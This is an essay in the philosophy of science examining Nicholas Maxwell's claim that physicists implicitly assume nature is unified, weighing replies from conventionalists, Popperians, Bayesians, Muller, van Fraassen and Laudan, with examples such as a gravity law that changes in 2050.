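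Past experience fits the principle that nature is uniform until the end of 2050 just as well as it fits the principle that nature is always uniform. Maxwell remarks that we have very good evidence for future exceptions, since the theories that fit the data best all predict them. He means this as a reason not to go by fit alone. The principle that nature is always uniform also fails to exclude some rivals to Newton's law. An inverse-cube law for gold spheres would satisfy it, as long as the spheres obeyed that law at all times and places.

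Norton replaces the general principle with many local facts. This avoids one large assumption, but each local fact has patchwork rivals of its own.

### Convenience

Conventionalists hold that a law with no exceptions is merely easier to use. This account works well for rivals that differ from Newton's law only in description. Muller, for example, imagines that gravity is two forces, an attraction twice as strong as Newton's and a repulsion as strong as Newton's attraction. No experiment could distinguish this theory from Newton's, so physicists can choose the simpler version without claiming anything about the world.

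The 2050 rival leads to different predictions. Maxwell gives the example of an engineer designing a bridge. For every accepted law about the strength of steel, there is a patchwork rival that predicts the bridge will collapse. If it did collapse, shorter calculations would hardly justify having relied on the accepted law. An engineer who risks lives on that law must believe that the rivals are wrong about this bridge.

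Poincaré, the best-known conventionalist, would probably have agreed, since he admitted that physicists who generalise from measurements presuppose that nature is unified and simple. So for laws that make predictions, he had already conceded most of what Maxwell wants.

### Popper's rules

Forrester, in *Nicholas Maxwell's Bad Epistemology*, thinks that Popper's demand for testable content and his ban on ad hoc repairs already exclude Maxwell's rivals. A theory must give correct and unambiguous predictions wherever anyone could test it in principle, not only where people have tested it. Forrester doubts that any ad hoc theory could do this, and complains that Maxwell doesn't say how to add the corrections that relativity requires.

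That complaint is fair, since the examples are only sketches, but someone with patience could write the missing clauses. The 2050 rival would then be exactly as testable as Newton's law. It forbids just as many observations, though we will have to wait to check for some of them. Maxwell also describes rivals with an extra postulate that has already passed independent tests. These have more content than Newton's law, so Popper's rule would favour them. Popper meant his ban for changes that rescue a theory after a failed prediction, and the rival about gold spheres is not such a change.

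Popper also preferred laws stated in universal terms. This would exclude a law that names the year 2050, but not one that mentions "gold" or "ten thousand tons", because those terms are universal.

Popper's followers also object that Maxwell is asking for the impossible. David Miller, one of the best known of them, says the argument demands a justification for scientific theories, when science consists of guesses and criticism. Maxwell answers that he isn't trying to justify the thesis that nature is unified. He wants physicists to state it because nobody can justify it, so that they can criticise it like any other conjecture. This seems a good answer, because a Popperian who says physicists merely guess that there are no strange exceptions already accepts that they assume this.

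### Higher priors for simple theories

Bayesians can't use the evidence to choose between Newton's law and the 2050 rival, because the Bayes factor is 1, as it was for the natural numbers and the Niven numbers. The patchworks that fit better are a worse problem. If a patchwork law added the observed 45 arcseconds a century to Mercury's motion, the evidence would favor it overwhelmingly over Newton's law and slightly over general relativity, by a Bayes factor of 1.08. Bayesians must therefore give such laws extremely low priors.

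The best Bayesian argument for giving the rivals low prior probabilities is mathematical. There are infinitely many rivals, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so nearly all of them must have a tiny prior. This argument seems to require no opinion about nature.

But the rules of probability don't specify which theories should get the larger shares. Somebody could give the 2050 rival a prior of 0.9 and Newton's law almost nothing without breaking any rule. Giving each rival a low prior isn't enough either. Suppose an engineer gives Newton's law a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 equally among 36,500 rivals, one for each day of the next century on which gravity might change. Each rival has a probability of only about 1 in 73,000, but together they imply a one-in-eight chance that gravity will change within 25 years. To trust the bridge, the engineer has to think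 that all the rivals together are improbable, which is a belief about the world.

Some Bayesians and other philosophers say instead that evidence confirms a unified theory more strongly than a disunified one. Maxwell replies that this rule would succeed in some universes and fail in others, so anyone who adopts it is assuming that it succeeds in ours.

Bayesians can accept this and still keep part of standard empiricism. If physicists kept finding real exceptions for particular substances, a sensible Bayesian would come to expect more of them. Evidence can therefore change the general belief that nature has few exceptions, but it can't directly change the preference for Newton's law over a particular untested rival. In the case of the gold spheres, that preference may never be tested.

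### Muller's defence of empiricism

Muller accepts that physicists reject every patchwork theory, and that in doing so they accept a substantial thesis about the universe, but he denies that the thesis is metaphysical. By Maxwell's own definition, a metaphysical thesis is too imprecise to yield definite predictions. But the thesis that nature isn't a patchwork leads physicists to definite expectations, such as that two gold spheres will attract each other by the inverse-square law. If experiments repeatedly contradicted these expectations, nobody would go on accepting the thesis.

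Maxwell's list of sixteen objections contains two replies to this, though it doesn't answer Muller by name. He agrees that physicists should revise their assumptions about unity in light of their success, as his hierarchy allows. He also argues that however untidy nature turned out to be, physicists would still reject even untidier theories that fitted the facts better. So they would still be making an assumption, though a different one.

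Mercury's orbit suggests that the thesis is harder to refute than Muller makes it sound. When the planet did not move as the unified law predicted, astronomers proposed unseen matter or a different exponent, but never questioned the assumption that one law covers all the planets, and Einstein proved them right to keep it. Physicists who found gold spheres repelling each other would probably react in the same way and look for a deeper law. Still, Muller is surely right that they would not do so forever. If evidence could eventually lead physicists to abandon the assumption, then they don't hold it entirely independently of evidence, and Maxwell's fifth step is too strong.

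Muller's other objection is to the fourth step, the inference from what physicists do to what they assume. People can do the same thing for different reasons. Physicists might reject patchwork theories because they find them ugly (Steven Weinberg said that physicists wouldn't accept a final theory unless it was beautiful) or because the theories are awkward to use. Neither reason involves an opinion about the universe. Muller doesn't really believe these explanations, and thinks it more likely that physicists feel nature just doesn't work as a patchwork. He needs them only to show that Maxwell is inferring the best explanation of physicists' behaviour, a kind of inference that van Fraassen rejects.

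The bridge example is a good reply to this. Physicists could choose theories of the early universe for their beauty without much harm, but engineers who chose the laws of steel for that reason would be reckless. Engineers use the same unified laws and nobody thinks them reckless, so they must believe that the laws will hold. But they can believe this without holding a general thesis about patchworks. Muller is right that anyone who accepts Newton's law must reject everything incompatible with it, one rival at a time. But someone who had accepted the 2050 rival would have to reject Newton's law in the same way, so this doesn't explain why everybody started with Newton's.

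Muller also denies that van Fraassen's constructive empiricism is a version of standard empiricism. Van Fraassen lets scientists use simplicity and explanatory power in deciding which theories to accept. He can accept, for practical purposes, that nature isn't a patchwork, and can even believe that no patchwork theory is right about everything observable. Muller concedes that constructive empiricism is a version of standard empiricism if standard empiricism forbids only metaphysical theses that count as scientific knowledge.

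Maxwell considers a hierarchy of assumptions about observable events alone, which he thinks even van Fraassen might accept, but he finds it odd. If atoms exist, they explain why millions of substances behave as they do. If substances only behave as if atoms existed, we have only millions of separate facts, and a theory with a few exceptions is hardly less unified than one with none. Van Fraassen could reply that he prefers the theory without exceptions because it is easier to use. This reply fails against the 2050 rival, whose predictions about observable events differ from those of Newton's law. A constructive empiricist who accepts Newton's law for the planets believes that they will still follow it in 2051, and has no more evidence for this than anyone else.

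### Have the aims of science changed?

Maxwell thinks the aim of physics changes because physicists revise the assumptions built into it. Larry Laudan, who with Rachel Laudan studied how geologists came to accept drift, also denied that science has a fixed aim, but argued from history. Freedman (2006) describes his position in *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism*. On an older picture, which Laudan attributed to Kuhn, scientists settle disputes about facts by appealing to methods and disputes about methods by appealing to aims, but have no rational way to settle disputes about aims. *Review of Larry Laudan, Science and Values* (1986) notes that Laudan especially wanted to challenge that last claim. He thought scientists can use what they know about the world and about their methods to criticise an aim, and should drop it if they find nobody can achieve it.

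Inductivists' retreat from proof to high probability fits this description.

For Laudan, rules of method are advice about how to reach an aim. "Avoid ad hoc hypotheses" is short for "if you want very risky theories, avoid ad hoc hypotheses". Similarly, if physicists want reliable predictions, rejecting patchwork rivals to Newton's law is good advice only if nature has few strange exceptions. The claim that nature has few such exceptions therefore becomes part of a claim about which methods work.

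Cíntora, in *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims*, objects that a ban on unachievable aims would also rule out ideals. An experimenter can sensibly try to remove every source of error while knowing that some will remain. Freedman argues that because Laudan learned from the history of science that scientists give up impossible aims, this rule could change too, which would leave no fixed standard for judging whether a change of aim was rational. Freedman accepts the relativism that follows but thinks we can still criticise scientists as irrational.

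Laudan's argument counts against standard empiricism, as Maxwell defines it, only if the changes affect which theories scientists accept, and not just what they say. Newton's successors could stop claiming that his law was proved and still accept it for the same reasons.

The treatment of patchworks is a better test because it concerns acceptance directly, and it does seem to have changed. For most of two thousand years, European scholars accepted one set of laws for the heavens, where bodies moved in circles, and another for the Earth, where heavy things fell. By Maxwell's count, that is a serious lack of unity, of the same kind as a law that changes in 2050. Supporters of this division didn't regard the boundary at the Moon as a strange exception. It became one after Newton calculated that the Moon falls towards the Earth as a stone does.
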